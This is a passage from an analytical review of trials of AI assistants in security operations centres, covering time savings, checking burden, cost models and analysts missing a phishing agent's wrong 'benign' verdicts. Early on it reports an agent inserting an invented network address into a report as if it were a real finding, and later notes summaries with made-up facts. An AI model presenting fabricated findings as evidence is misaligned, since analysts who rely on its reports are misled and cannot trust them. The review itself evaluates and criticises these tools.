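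Such a line would make the agent's verdicts match the analysts' more often, but not necessarily make them more accurate. The analysts closed these alerts because most tunnels on the network are harmless, not because of evidence about the particular tunnel in each alert. If one tunnel in 200 belonged to an intruder, analysts who closed all 15 alerts without further checks would have a 93% chance of being right every time, and would learn nothing about the risk from their success. The draft's "uncertain" may have been the fairer summary of the evidence in the ticket. It would be better to tell the agent how to distinguish a student's tunnel from a suspicious one, for example by the type of device and its owner.

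The agent's most worrying error also came on a tunnel ticket. Its draft flagged a tunnel address as suspicious. The address was in the right format but appeared in neither the alert nor any of the agent's tool results, which the analyst found out only by asking where it had come from. On two other tickets the agent called a tool incorrectly and got a visible error, but the invented address looked like every other finding in the report.

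The discovery shows that one analyst checked one claim, though Banstola and colleagues take it as a sign that analysts remained vigilant. The researchers recorded no other invented claims in 108 tickets, so they had little opportunity to see how often analysts would catch one. Experiments that give people deliberately wrong verdicts are a better test.

### Did the agent save time?

The researchers measured how long an analyst took to close a ticket after loading it into the agent. For tickets done by hand, they had only the estimates analysts had given in interviews beforehand. The table covers the three analysts with enough tickets to compare.

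| Analyst | Tickets | Median time with the agent | Own estimate by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 42 | 9.9 minutes | 10 to 20 minutes |
| A3 | 39 | 7.6 minutes | About 15 minutes |
| A5 | 19 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes if routine, 20 to 30 if complex |

The recorded times included periods when an analyst was dealing with something else, so the true working times were probably shorter. One ticket stayed open for about five days.

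Banstola and colleagues estimate that the agent saved these three people 30% to 50% of their time. The estimate is believable for A3. For A2, the saving could be anything from almost nothing to half. A5's figures are hard to reconcile. The measured median with the agent is more than twice A5's estimate for a routine ticket, yet A5 said afterwards that the agent saved 10 minutes per ticket. That would mean a typical ticket took about 31 minutes by hand, longer than A5's estimate for a complex one. Interruptions could explain some of the discrepancy, and so could A5 tending to give the agent harder tickets.

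An earlier test, described in Banstola and colleagues' first paper, timed both methods. The two doctoral students processed eight tickets twice, once by hand and once with the agent, and alternated which came first. They report an average time saving of about 40%, but the order made a large difference. The agent cut the total time by 56% on the four tickets the students had already done by hand, and by only 4% on the four where they used the agent first.

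A fairer comparison uses only first attempts, when the ticket was new to the person handling it. These averaged about 16 minutes by hand and 10 minutes with the agent, or 37% less. This is in line with what the other analysts later said, but each average comes from a different set of four tickets, and the people who timed the work had built the agent.

None of these figures separates time spent checking a draft from time spent waiting for it, so it is unclear from them whether analysts saved time by working more efficiently or by checking less. A2 said the agent left more time for "going more in depth on the ticket". Towards the end of the study, A2 also said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion."

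### Three tools in a multinational company

*A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that used similar methods in a very different SOC. Two doctoral students joined the security team of a multinational company for six months in 2025. Everyone worked remotely, so the students observed their colleagues through video meetings and shared screens. The 18 participants included analysts, managers and members of neighbouring security teams. Xinming Ou and Daniel Lende co-wrote the papers on both this study and the one at the university, so findings that the two share are not fully independent.

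Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues report in *Non-Disruptive Disruption* that the company's security vendor handled ordinary investigations and passed on those that needed more expertise or internal information. The company's own analysts therefore got many of the cases where local knowledge mattered most.

The students built three tools on one platform, using small models that ran on the company's own systems. One tool turned a request in plain language into a SIEM search. Another drafted an account of how and why an incident had happened. The third looked for machines whose security software had stopped reporting and drafted an email to each owner.

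The search tool changed most in response to analysts. It found the three stored examples most similar to a request and gave them to the model as a guide. At first, nearly all the examples came from the vendor's website, and only one from the students' own experience of an investigation. Searches that could not draw on that example were noticeably worse, and some contained generic or invented values. Analysts complained and asked for a separate window where they could paste the logs from an alert. They also began to supply examples from their own work. Hahn and colleagues report that analysts then used the tool more often and found it much less disruptive.

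Getting those examples was difficult. Analysts were willing to discuss their methods, but writing them down interrupted their work, and Hahn and colleagues found that the task became a priority only when the SOC's director required it. This difficulty is much less visible in the university study, where the two students had learned the procedures by doing the job for months and wrote the first set of instructions themselves.

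The tool for finding silent machines ran into a different obstacle. To save any real work, it had to query the company's internal systems by itself, but the company's AI governance team had approved only a narrower plan. Further discussions produced no new approval, so analysts kept supplying the data by hand, an arrangement the researchers had already found to be of little help.

According to Hahn and colleagues, analysts treated the tools' outputs as provisional and judged them by whether they could inspect a result quickly, whether similar inputs gave similar results, and whether the tool saved more effort than checking its output took. The first criterion is close to what the university researchers call verifiability, and it emerged here without any screenshots.

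The evidence that the tools helped comes from field notes, interviews and analysts' accounts of their own use. The researchers tested four models for speed and for choosing the right tool, but they did not measure whether analysts became more accurate or worked faster. A month after the researchers left, two of three analysts said the tools were still in use. One said that theirs was not an everyday tool but was useful for unfamiliar things. A new recruit regularly used the incident tool and began investigations with it. Analysts who spent months helping friendly researchers build the tools may be reluctant to call them useless, so these comments are better evidence of what analysts wanted from the tools than of how well the tools worked.

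### An agent as an apprentice

In both projects, people had to put local knowledge into words before a tool could use it. Albanese and colleagues propose an agent that would pick up much of this knowledge on the job, as an apprentice does. Their paper, led from George Mason University, mainly sets out this idea and includes a small case study. Four of its eight authors also worked on the university study, and the case study describes an early agent of the same design in a university SOC, so the paper is not independent evidence.

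The proposed agent would record its conversations with analysts. A researcher working alongside them would note what the conversations left out, such as why an analyst closed an alert. The researchers would then use both records to rewrite the agent's instructions, add documents for it to consult, or train the model further on corrected answers.

The prototype did none of this learning. It could query VirusTotal and Splunk. The researchers ran it on ten real tickets, then investigated the same tickets by hand. It found relevant information about the threat in eight cases. In the other two it produced irrelevant or invented details, including internet addresses and domain names that did not belong to the incident. It then sent some of these to its lookup tools, and the reports were wrong. With only ten tickets, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 94%. The researchers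 did not time the work under controlled conditions.

Albanese and colleagues see early signs of tacit reasoning in the prototype because it marked some alerts as low priority when the activity resembled harmless network scans. This reading is generous, since any model trained on security documents will have been trained on descriptions of harmless scans, while the knowledge that settled the tunnel alerts was about one university's students.

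They are more cautious about the learning itself, and warn that an agent which learns from analysts could reinforce their biases. For example, if analysts routinely close the tunnel alerts without checking the device, an agent trained on their decisions will learn to do the same, and its drafts will then reinforce the habit. They suggest measuring progress partly by the number of exchanges an analyst needs to get useful information, but this would not reveal the problem, because the number also falls when analysts stop asking questions. They plan to have a researcher review the conversations for factual errors before the agent learns from them, but a reviewer who sees only the conversation cannot tell whether a tunnel that everyone called harmless was in fact harmless.

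## Does an assistant reduce the workload or turn it into checking?

An assistant partly reduces the workload and partly turns it into checking. In most trials so far, people with an assistant finished sooner, but checking its output took up part of the time they saved on searching and writing. The net saving depends on how long the checking takes and how often the analyst has to discard a draft and start again. The answer also depends on what "workload" means, which can be the minutes an analyst spends on a ticket, the number of tickets waiting, or the mental effort of the job.

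### Minutes, queues and mental effort

Minutes per ticket are the easiest to measure, and they are what Banstola and colleagues counted at the university.

Handling each alert faster doesn't necessarily reduce analysts' workload. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) cites a 2023 survey by Vectra AI, which sells threat-detection tools. The SOC teams surveyed received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and could not act on 67% of them. If an assistant halved the time per alert, a team in that position could handle 66% of its alerts instead of 33%, but its analysts would be just as busy.

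The average time analysts spend per alert can rise while their total work falls. Suppose a team gets 80 alerts that take 5 minutes each and 20 that take 30 minutes each, an average of 10 minutes. If software closes the 80 easy ones, the average triples to 30 minutes, but the total drops from nearly 17 hours to 10.

Researchers often measure mental effort with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Hart and Staveland developed at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s. People fill it in after a task, rating mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), a robotics study, uses a common version with 21-point scales and takes the mean of the six ratings as the overall score. The original method also weighted each scale, but according to *Synthetic TLX* (2026), most researchers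 now omit the weights because they take time and have no clear benefit.

The mean workload score can hide a shift from investigating to checking. Suppose an analyst rates a manual investigation 14 for mental demand, 2 for physical demand, 12 for time pressure, 8 for performance (where a high score means doing badly), 13 for effort and 11 for frustration. The mean is 10. With an assistant that gathers evidence quickly but needs close checking, time pressure might fall to 8 while mental demand rises to 17 and frustration to 12. If the other ratings stay the same, the mean is still 10.

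Ndichu and colleagues recommend that studies of language-model assistants report both NASA-TLX scores and the change in investigation time. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) measured both in an experiment on explanations, and the kind of explanation that took the most mental effort did not give the fastest triage. Google and Microsoft, whose studies supply most of the evidence on time, wrote their own questions about effort instead of using NASA-TLX, so their results are hard to compare with those of other studies.

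### When a draft saves time

An assistant saves time only if waiting for drafts, checking them and redoing the rejected ones takes less time than doing all the work by hand. If *M* is the manual time per ticket, *w* the waiting time, *c* the checking time and *q* the share of drafts the analyst rejects, the condition is

*w* + *c* + *qM* < *M*, or equivalently *w* + *c* < (1 − *q*)*M*.

One analyst at the university estimated that a ticket takes about 15 minutes by hand, and analysts there wrote their own report on 9% of tickets. With those figures, the assistant saves time only if waiting for its draft and checking it take less than 13.7 minutes per ticket. Analysts also rewrote much of some drafts they kept. If every draft with a reuse score below 75% counts as rejected, the share of rejected drafts rises to 26% and the limit falls to 11.1 minutes.

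Short tasks leave much less time for waiting and checking. If a task takes two minutes by hand and the analyst rejects one draft in ten, waiting and checking must together take under 1.8 minutes to save time, and a slow agent could use up most of that. Waiting matters less if the analyst can work on another ticket in the meantime, although switching between tickets also takes effort.

The formula assumes that after rejecting a draft, the analyst has exactly as much work left as a full manual investigation would take. There may be less if the evidence in the draft is still useful, or more if the draft sends the analyst after a false lead.

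An analyst can also meet the condition by not checking at all. When *c* is zero, almost any assistant saves time, including a bad one, so a measured saving is good news only if someone also measured accuracy. Screenshots and other verification aids are valuable because they shorten the checking without removing it.

### Google's incident summaries

Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, studied the summary that an analyst writes when an investigation ends. Google was evaluating its own assistant, the Gemini 1.5 Flash model, and employed six of the seven researchers and all 18 analysts. The analysts were unusually experienced, and 12 had worked on security incidents for more than ten years.

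The team chose 50 closed incidents from 2022 and 2023, ten from each of five common types, such as malware and phishing. Fifteen analysts read the tickets and compared the original human summaries with ones that Gemini had written alone. One analyst complained of hallucinations in a summary that a colleague had written, when the summaries were labelled only A and B.

Analysts preferred the human summary to the automatic one in 128 of 211 comparisons (61%), mainly because of factual errors in the automatic summaries. They found errors or imprecise claims in the automatic summary in 42% of comparisons, and in the human one in 4%. One automatic summary implied that malware had never run, although its first stage had. Another gave an incident's internal codename as the name of the malware.

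Comments about omissions were much more balanced. Analysts criticised the automatic summary for leaving out important details in 35% of comparisons, but in 41% they praised it for including relevant ones, many of which the human summary lacked. These figures count comparisons, so a single bad summary could be counted several times.

In the next experiment, analysts wrote 67 summaries from scratch and produced 75 by editing an automatic draft. Editing took 250 seconds on average and writing from scratch took 310, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.21). Both times included reading an unfamiliar ticket, which may have taken longer than the writing. An analyst who had just finished the investigation would already know the facts and could write or check a summary faster. A draft could also save little typing, because the original human summaries had a median length of only 264 characters.

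The results on effort favour the assistant more clearly. Analysts found editing easier than starting from scratch for 48% of the drafts and harder for 17%, even though they reported correcting factual errors in 59%. Of the 13 who completed a follow-up survey, seven found writing from scratch more mentally demanding and four found editing more demanding. Those who disliked the drafts mostly complained about having to check facts. One said that when the model made things up, editing took longer than writing the summary themselves.

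Two other analysts then compared the 75 joint summaries with the originals. They preferred the joint version in 77% of 150 comparisons and rated the two equal in another 11%. This is encouraging, but the comparison was uneven. Analysts had written the originals during real work, perhaps in a hurry, whereas those in the experiment could consult written criteria for a good summary. The 67 summaries that analysts wrote from scratch under the same conditions would have been a fairer comparison, but the evaluators did not judge them. Nor did they count the errors and omissions left in the joint summaries, so it is unclear how well the editing worked.

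Gemini 1.5 Flash was a small model from 2024, and a current one would probably make fewer errors. Analysts would then have fewer corrections to make, but an analyst who doesn't know which drafts contain errors still has to check them all.

### Microsoft's early trial of Security Copilot

Microsoft ran the best-known trial of a built-in assistant, also on its own product. Edelman, Bono and colleagues (2024) report two rounds in *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security Whitepaper*. The first, in October 2023, had 149 novices, who did not need security expertise to take part, and the second, that winter, had 147 security professionals. Everyone worked in a copy of Microsoft's security console that contained a ransomware attack and an email fraud, and a randomly chosen half also had Copilot. They all answered multiple-choice questions about scripts, the incident and the right response,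 and wrote a summary.

| Task | Novices with Copilot | Professionals with Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing scripts | 22.0% faster | 10.1% faster |
| Questions about the incident | 16.7% faster | 20.5% faster |
| Writing a summary | 28.5% faster | 46.2% faster |
| Choosing a response | 19.2% faster | 26.3% slower |
| All tasks | 25.9% faster | 23.1% faster |

These figures compare the groups at equal accuracy. The raw difference was five minutes, but comparing raw times would have been misleading because many novices without Copilot gave up or guessed, which is quick. Edelman and colleagues estimated how the control group's time rose with its accuracy, then calculated how long that group would have needed to match the Copilot group's accuracy. The adjustment is sensible, but it makes the 25.9% partly a projection about scores that the control group did not reach.

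Novices with Copilot believed it had saved them 38 minutes. Edelman and colleagues suggest they may have been thinking of how long work of the same quality would have taken them without Copilot. Even so, the gap is a reason to be careful with users' own estimates of time saved, including those from the university. When asked whether the task was a lot of effort, novices with Copilot averaged 53.5 on a 100-point agreement scale, against 64.0 for those without it. Both groups found the work about equally draining.

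The professionals probably responded more slowly because they had to wait for Copilot, which often took 20 seconds or more to open. Choosing a response was by far the shortest task, so a delay of that length would have slowed it the most in relative terms. But a single 20-second wait would explain the whole slowdown only if the task took little more than a minute without Copilot. Professionals may also have spent time reading advice they did not need.

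The largest saving, on summaries, is the least convincing. Participants could paste in Copilot's summary unchanged, and a language model graded the summaries by counting how many of 15 key facts they contained. The model was not told to check for unsupported claims, which were the main fault Google's analysts found in automatic summaries. A participant who pasted in a summary with two invented details could still have scored well for both speed and content.

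The tasks also matched Copilot's features closely, as Edelman and colleagues acknowledge, and the professionals had to work without their usual tools. The trial is good evidence that an assistant from 2023 could speed up selected tasks, but it provides little evidence about a whole shift.

### The 30% figure from Microsoft's customers

Microsoft has also studied real incidents at organisations that use its products. In November 2024 its researchers reported that adopting its generative AI tool was associated with a 30% lower mean time to resolve an incident. They compared adopters with non-adopters using difference-in-differences, a method that compares how much each group changed:

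estimated effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (non-adopters after − non-adopters before).

In an invented example, adopters' average falls from 12 hours to 7, while non-adopters' falls from 10 to 8. Adopters improved by five hours and non-adopters by two without the tool, so the method gives an estimated effect of three hours for adoption. By this estimate, adopters would have averaged 10 hours without the tool, and the tool cut that by 30%.

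The calculation is right only if both groups would have improved equally without the tool. That is doubtful here, because the organisations chose whether and when to buy it. A company that buys an assistant may also be hiring analysts or rewriting its playbooks at the same time, and the method would attribute the whole improvement to the assistant. Or it may buy one after an unusually bad quarter, when resolution times were likely to fall anyway. Checking that the two groups had similar trends beforehand helps, but it can't show what else changed when an organisation adopted the tool. Microsoft's researchers acknowledge that they can't draw a causal conclusion, because there are factors they could not observe.

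Resolution time is also a poor measure of work. It normally runs from the start of an incident to its end, so an incident left untouched over a weekend adds two days even though nobody worked on it. A team could cut its average by a third just by closing old incidents sooner.

In Microsoft's follow-up study, *Generative AI in Live Operations*, Bono, Grana and colleagues (2025) found that adopting Copilot was associated with 23% fewer alerts per incident and 68% fewer reopened incidents. Analysts also classified data-loss alerts 18% faster, but only when the alerts were genuine, and false alarms take up much of a SOC's time. The study repeats the warning that adoption may not have caused these differences. Microsoft omits this warning in marketing material, which says that Copilot "reduces the number of alerts per incident by 23%". Fewer alerts might mean that analysts stopped attacks earlier,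 as Microsoft suggests, or that adopters turned off some noisy detection rules.

No independent group appears to have repeated either study. Microsoft holds the customer data, so outsiders would need its help or their own agreements with many SOCs.

### Which inputs decide whether an assistant pays

Casoria, Araldo and colleagues (2026), in *From Hype to ROI*, build the checking-time condition into a model of a SOC's costs. They had no outside funding. In their model, *E* is the share of the assistant's answers that are right. The speed ratio *η* is the share of the manual time that an analyst still spends when the answer is right, including writing the request and checking the result. When the answer is wrong, the analyst redoes the task and also pays a penalty, *β*, for the wasted attempt. Analysts' time as a share of the manual time is then

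*Eη* + (1 − *E*)(1 + *β*).

In the standard case, the analyst notices an error only after finishing the assisted attempt, so *β* equals *η*. The formula simplifies to *η* + 1 − *E*, and the assistant saves time only if *η* is smaller than *E*. For example, if checking takes 75% of the manual time, more than 75% of the answers must be right.

Casoria and colleagues set *η* at 0.75. The table shows the results of their formula at five of the accuracy levels they tested, excluding software costs. In the last column, correct answers need no human time, and analysts redo only the wrong ones.

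| Share of answers right | Time saved if analysts notice errors late | Time saved if they notice errors at once | Time saved if correct answers need no checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 17% | 23% | 92% |
| 88% | 13% | 22% | 88% |
| 75% | None | 19% | 75% |
| 58% | 17% lost | 15% | 58% |
| 45% | 30% lost | 11% | 45% |

They then ran 10,000 simulations of each set-up, varying the uncertain inputs, to estimate how much an organisation could spend on introducing the assistant and still expect a profit. In the standard case, only the more accurate cloud models were reliably profitable, and only when the cost of introducing them, spread over three years, stayed below about 10% of what the SOC had been spending on analysts. That limit rose to about 20% when errors were obvious at once, and to between 80% and 90% when no checking was needed.

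The price of a cloud model hardly matters. On their inputs, the most accurate one costs about $110 a day, while analysts' time costs about $4,800. The number of alerts matters little either, because costs and savings grow together. But their most accurate in-house model needs five rented processors at $960 a day, and the 13% of analysts' time it saves is worth only about $630. SOCs that keep their data in-house for privacy could therefore lose money unless they use smaller models or handle many more alerts.

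Most of the set-ups they tested were unprofitable, but several of their inputs are weak. The speed ratio rests largely on Microsoft's results. Microsoft's trial timed whole tasks, so its savings already account for time that people lost to wrong answers, and adding a penalty for errors probably counts some of that loss twice. They also cite the eSentire study as evidence of reduced workload, which it did not measure. The accuracy figures come mainly from multiple-choice tests of security knowledge, many of them taken by models that are now obsolete. Finally, they assume that older automation removes every false alarm, so that analysts receive only the 208 genuine alerts out of 1,000 a day, but few SOCs have automation that accurate.

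The ranking of the inputs follows from the formula, so it is more reliable than the estimate of profits. Even an assistant that was always right would save only 25% of analysts' time if using and checking it took 75% as long as the manual work. Above a certain accuracy, most of the remaining gain has to come from spending less time on correct answers.

The savings in the table assume that analysts catch every error, which is unlikely when nobody checks the model's output. Casoria and colleagues calculate that, with their most accurate model and no checking, one additional breach every seven years would eliminate the profit, based on the average US breach cost of $10.22 million.

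### Where the saved time goes

The economic model counts an hour saved as money saved, which is true only if the SOC pays for fewer hours or avoids hiring someone. Small teams would find either difficult. A ten-person team averages 2.4 people on shift around the clock. A 17% saving is worth nearly two posts, but cutting two posts would lower the average to 1.9 and leave some shifts with only one person. Such a team is more likely to spend the saved time on alerts that nobody used to read.

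The time saved might also go into deeper investigation, as an analyst at the university said it did. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports Microsoft's trial of its own phishing agent. Analysts with the agent spent 53% more time on malicious emails, and most of the gain in productivity came from harmless emails they no longer had to review. The trial used a fixed set of emails, though, and a manager with a backlog might well ask analysts to close more tickets instead. Nobody has yet followed a SOC for long enough to find out which happens.

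Some of the time analysts spend writing summaries is useful. One of Google's analysts valued the task because it made them step back and check that the investigation had followed every reasonable lead and answered the original questions. It also made the case easier to remember weeks later. Kramer and colleagues leave open whether analysts should keep writing summaries themselves for the sake of the thinking involved. An analyst who edits an assistant's draft may still do some of that thinking, but is less likely to notice a lead that both the investigation and the draft have left out.

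## Do analysts notice when the assistant is wrong?

Analysts often don't notice when the assistant wrongly calls an attack harmless. The best experiment on the question is Bono's trial of Microsoft's phishing agent, which sorts the suspicious emails that employees report to their security team. Analysts using the agent missed 46% of the attacks it had wrongly judged harmless, while analysts without it missed 17% of the same attacks. Wrong "malicious" verdicts had a smaller effect, if any.

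### How Microsoft's phishing trial worked

Bono recruited 167 security analysts from outside Microsoft. About a quarter had less than a year's experience, and about a third had more than three. Each judged 25 emails as malicious or not, one at a time, and could not go back. For each email, they could open a folder containing a screenshot, its text, a list of its links and screenshots of the linked pages.

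Bono assigned the analysts at random to three groups. The 52 in the control group saw the emails in random order and heard nothing about AI. Another 59 started with the emails that the agent had judged malicious, but did not know that an agent had sorted them. The remaining 56 saw the emails in the same order, along with the agent's verdicts and a short written reason for each.

The 93 emails were real ones that Microsoft employees had reported, and expert graders judged 11 of them to be malicious. The agent had judged all 93 correctly, so Bono added errors. To create a false negative, Bono changed the verdict on an attack to benign and replaced the reason with one written for a similar harmless email. For example, Bono gave a message impersonating Microsoft 365 the reason from a genuine Microsoft 365 message. Bono also created false positives, and made sure that no false reason obviously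 contradicted its email.

Each queue had four attacks and 19 harmless emails with correct verdicts, plus one planted false negative and one planted false positive. The agent therefore seemed to catch four of the five attacks. Bono told the analysts who saw the verdicts that about 80% of the "malicious" verdicts and about 95% of the "not malicious" verdicts were correct. Both figures matched the queue (four of five and 19 of 20), so these analysts knew roughly how many verdicts would be wrong.

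### Where the productivity gain came from

The trial's headline result, that analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many attacks per minute, is a calculation, and nobody in the trial worked that fast. Participants reviewed all 25 emails, but the product normally closes those it judges benign, so Bono calculated afterwards how fast they would have found attacks if they had seen only the emails marked malicious. He also assumed that the agent makes no mistakes and that about 12% of emails in the queue are attacks, as in the original 93. With the planted errors and the 20% attack rate that participants faced, the figure is 3.1.

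About 83% of the gain came from not reviewing the emails that the agent judged benign. Bono calculated this by applying the same rule to the group that saw only the agent's ordering. Those analysts had no verdicts or reasons, so their gain came only from reading fewer emails. The verdicts and reasons accounted for the other 17%.

The benefit comes mostly from reading fewer emails. If 12 of every 100 reported emails are attacks and an analyst reads only those 12, there is 88% less to read, even if the agent doesn't help with any single email. Analysts who had the agent's verdicts but read the whole queue took 11% less time than the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.47). Nearly all the benefit therefore depends on leaving the benign verdicts unchecked, which makes errors among them especially important.

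### What analysts missed

The table shows how often analysts reached the same verdict as the agent. The control group never saw the agent's verdicts, so its figures show how often people would have reached the same verdict anyway.

| Email and agent's verdict | Analysts with verdicts | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Attack, correctly judged malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, correctly judged benign | 86% | 65% |
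| Attack, wrongly judged benign | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless, wrongly judged malicious | 54% | 48% |

Each analyst had one planted false negative, so the third row compares about 26 of 56 analysts with 9 of 52. The gap of 29 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001), although the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 46 points.

The result in the last row is much less certain. Analysts who saw a false "malicious" verdict were not significantly more likely to judge the email malicious than the control group, but with groups this small, the true effect could be anything from 13 percentage points fewer such judgments to 24 more. The control group also judged those emails malicious almost half the time, so there were fewer correct judgments for a wrong verdict to change. Bono concludes that analysts did not rubber-stamp the malicious verdicts, and the extra time they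 spent on malicious emails is better evidence for this than the last row.

Benign verdicts also helped. Analysts who saw them wrongly flagged only 14% of the harmless emails in the second row, while the control group flagged 35%. Signal detection theory offers a way to weigh this benefit against the missed attacks. It separates how well people can tell attacks from harmless emails from how readily they call anything an attack. The usual measure of the first is

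*d*′ = *z*(share of attacks caught) − *z*(share of harmless emails flagged),

where *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. For the emails that the agent judged benign, *d*′ comes to about 1.3 in the control group and 1.2 in the group with verdicts, which is practically the same. The verdicts seem to have left people about as good at telling the emails apart, but made them want stronger evidence before calling one an attack.

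The trial also rewarded agreeing with the verdicts. Pay depended on speed and on a score that gave four points for recognising an attack and one for recognising a harmless email. An analyst who copied every verdict without opening any emails would have scored 35 points out of 40 and finished long before everyone else. Calculated from the rates in the table, the average score was about 29 in the control group and about 33 in the group with verdicts. Some of what looks like carelessness may have been a sensible response to the incentives, and a SOC that judges analysts by how many tickets they close creates similar incentives.

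The order of the emails may also explain part of the 29-point gap. Analysts with verdicts saw four of their five attacks among the first five emails, then had to find the last among 20 otherwise harmless ones. The control group's attacks were scattered through the queue. Results from the group that had the agent's ordering but no verdicts could show how much the order mattered, but Bono does not report how many of the planted false negatives that group missed.

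### How many attacks get through

An organisation cares about the total number of missed attacks, including those the agent finds but an analyst dismisses. If *a* is the agent's recall, *h*₁ the share of its correct "malicious" verdicts that analysts confirm and *h*₂ the share of its missed attacks that analysts catch, then

overall recall = *ah*₁ + (1 − *a*)*h*₂.

The table uses the trial's rates for an agent that catches 80% of attacks.

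| Arrangement | Calculation | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.8 × 82% + 0.2 × 83% | 82% |
| People review everything, with verdicts | 0.8 × 88% + 0.2 × 54% | 81% |
| People never review benign verdicts | 0.8 × 88% + 0.2 × 0% | 70% |

When analysts review all of the agent's verdicts, they catch about as many attacks as they do working alone. They catch more of the attacks the agent recognises and fewer of those it misses, and the two effects roughly cancel out. If nobody reviews the benign verdicts, recall is about 12 points lower than for analysts working alone.

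In Bono's own comparison, recall fell from 79% with manual work to 70% with the last arrangement. After an adjustment for analysts' experience, the estimated loss is 4 points and not statistically significant (p = 0.497). An estimate of 4 points with this p-value is compatible with anything from a loss of about 16 points to a gain of about 8. The results therefore don't rule out a large loss, or establish the "no protection costs" that Bono takes them to imply.

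One of Bono's research questions was whether recall would stay within a narrow band, such as 3 points above or below its level in manual work. Showing this would require the whole range of plausible values to fit inside the band, which would take roughly 15 times as many participants, even if the measured difference were zero.

The adjustment removes five points of the difference between the groups, which is puzzling. Bono found that analysts with less than a year's experience had recall 8 to 9 points higher than others, and these newer analysts made up 31% of the control group but only 20% of the group with verdicts. This imbalance alone would explain about one point of the difference.

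If nobody reads the emails that the agent judges benign, the arrangement also misses every attack among them, and unaided analysts caught 83% of those attacks. Only better detection of the attacks that the agent flags could make up for this loss, and the improvement there, from 82% to 88%, could be due to chance (p = 0.37). Even if the improvement is real, the agent would have to catch about 93% of attacks for the arrangement to match people working alone.

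### Is it best to hide the benign verdicts?

Analysts caught 54% of the planted false negatives, even though the agent had judged those emails benign and given a plausible reason. This counts against Bono's argument that there is little point in showing analysts the emails that the agent judges benign because they will probably agree with it.

Analysts would spend an estimated two hours reading emails for every attack they caught that the agent had missed. Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, 118 of which are attacks, and the agent has 80% precision and 80% recall. It would judge 882 emails benign, including about 24 attacks. At the trial's rates, analysts who read all 882 would catch 13 of the 24 and wrongly flag about 120 harmless emails. This would take about 26 hours if each email took just under two minutes. (The paper gives its times in seconds, but they make sense only as minutes.)

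The trial's scoring treats an attack as worth four harmless emails, and by that measure checking the emails the agent judged benign would not be worth the effort. It would be worthwhile if a missed attack let an intruder take over the finance director's mailbox. Bono's claim that hiding benign verdicts strikes "an optimal balance" therefore depends on how much harm a missed attack does, and equating it with four false alarms seems much too low. The claim also depends on the agent's accuracy, since analysts would find fewer attacks among the benign verdicts if the agent missed fewer. The trial provides good evidence that hiding these emails saves a great deal of work, but little that it is safe.

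A SOC could also show analysts the emails but hide the agent's benign verdicts. If analysts then caught 83% of the agent's misses, as the control group did, and still confirmed 88% of the attacks the agent flagged, overall recall would be 87%, higher than for any arrangement in the table. This would save little or no time, and it would work only if analysts could not guess the hidden verdicts. Once they knew the agent labelled every attack it found, an unlabelled email would look benign.

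### How far the trial's results carry over

Microsoft was testing its own product, although the paper gives enough detail for others to redo much of the analysis. The planted errors are a more serious limitation. Bono made the false negatives from attacks that the agent had recognised, and unaided analysts caught them about as often as other attacks. Attacks that the agent really misses may be harder for people to spot too, so reviewing the emails it marked benign might catch fewer of them than the trial suggests. On the other hand, real mistakes might be easier to spot if the agent's stated reason contradicts the email, and Bono removed such clues.

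Only 11 different attacks were available, so the results might change with another set of emails. The session lasted about an hour, and participants were using the agent for the first time. After six months of mostly correct verdicts, they might check its verdicts less often, or they might learn which kinds of email the agent gets wrong.

The queue also contained far more attacks than most analysts see. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) gave people in a simulated office job 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. The rarer the attacks were, the more likely each was to succeed. Sawyer and Hancock call this a paradox of automation, because a tool that removes most attacks makes people worse at spotting the rest. In the example of 1,000 reported emails, attacks make up less than 3% of the benign pile, so analysts reading through it would probably catch fewer than 13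 of them.

### Errors of commission and omission

Researchers who study automation distinguish two kinds of error that people make when an aid is wrong. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) defines an error of commission as following a wrong recommendation, and an error of omission as failing to notice a problem because the aid did not flag it. An analyst makes an error of commission by disabling an employee's account because the assistant wrongly called a login malicious, and an error of omission by overlooking an intruder's login because the assistant said nothing about it. A written "benign" verdict on an attack falls between the two, because the analyst follows a wrong recommendation and misses the attack as a result.

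Experiments often measure only errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared members of the US Military Academy with the general public, could not measure errors of omission because participants always received advice before they had a chance to correct themselves. Such a study would not show what people overlook when an assistant gives no advice.

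Benign verdicts probably get less checking partly because they are harder to check. One of the agent's sample reasons for a "malicious" verdict cited a fake DocuSign notice with a link to a suspicious domain, which an analyst can confirm from a screenshot. Its sample reason for a benign verdict was mainly that it had found no evidence of phishing, scams or malware. To confirm that, an analyst has to look for the evidence again, which is most of the original job. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work.

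A wrong "malicious" verdict leads to more work, during which someone may discover the mistake, whereas a "benign" verdict usually ends the investigation. Participants in the phishing trial also had good reason to check benign verdicts less, because Bono had told them these were right more often.

Some medical evidence supports the idea that people are especially likely to trust a system when its result is reassuring. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that automation bias is strongest when a machine labels a case normal. A small pilot study, *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, found that wrong "normal" results made radiologists miss far more disease.

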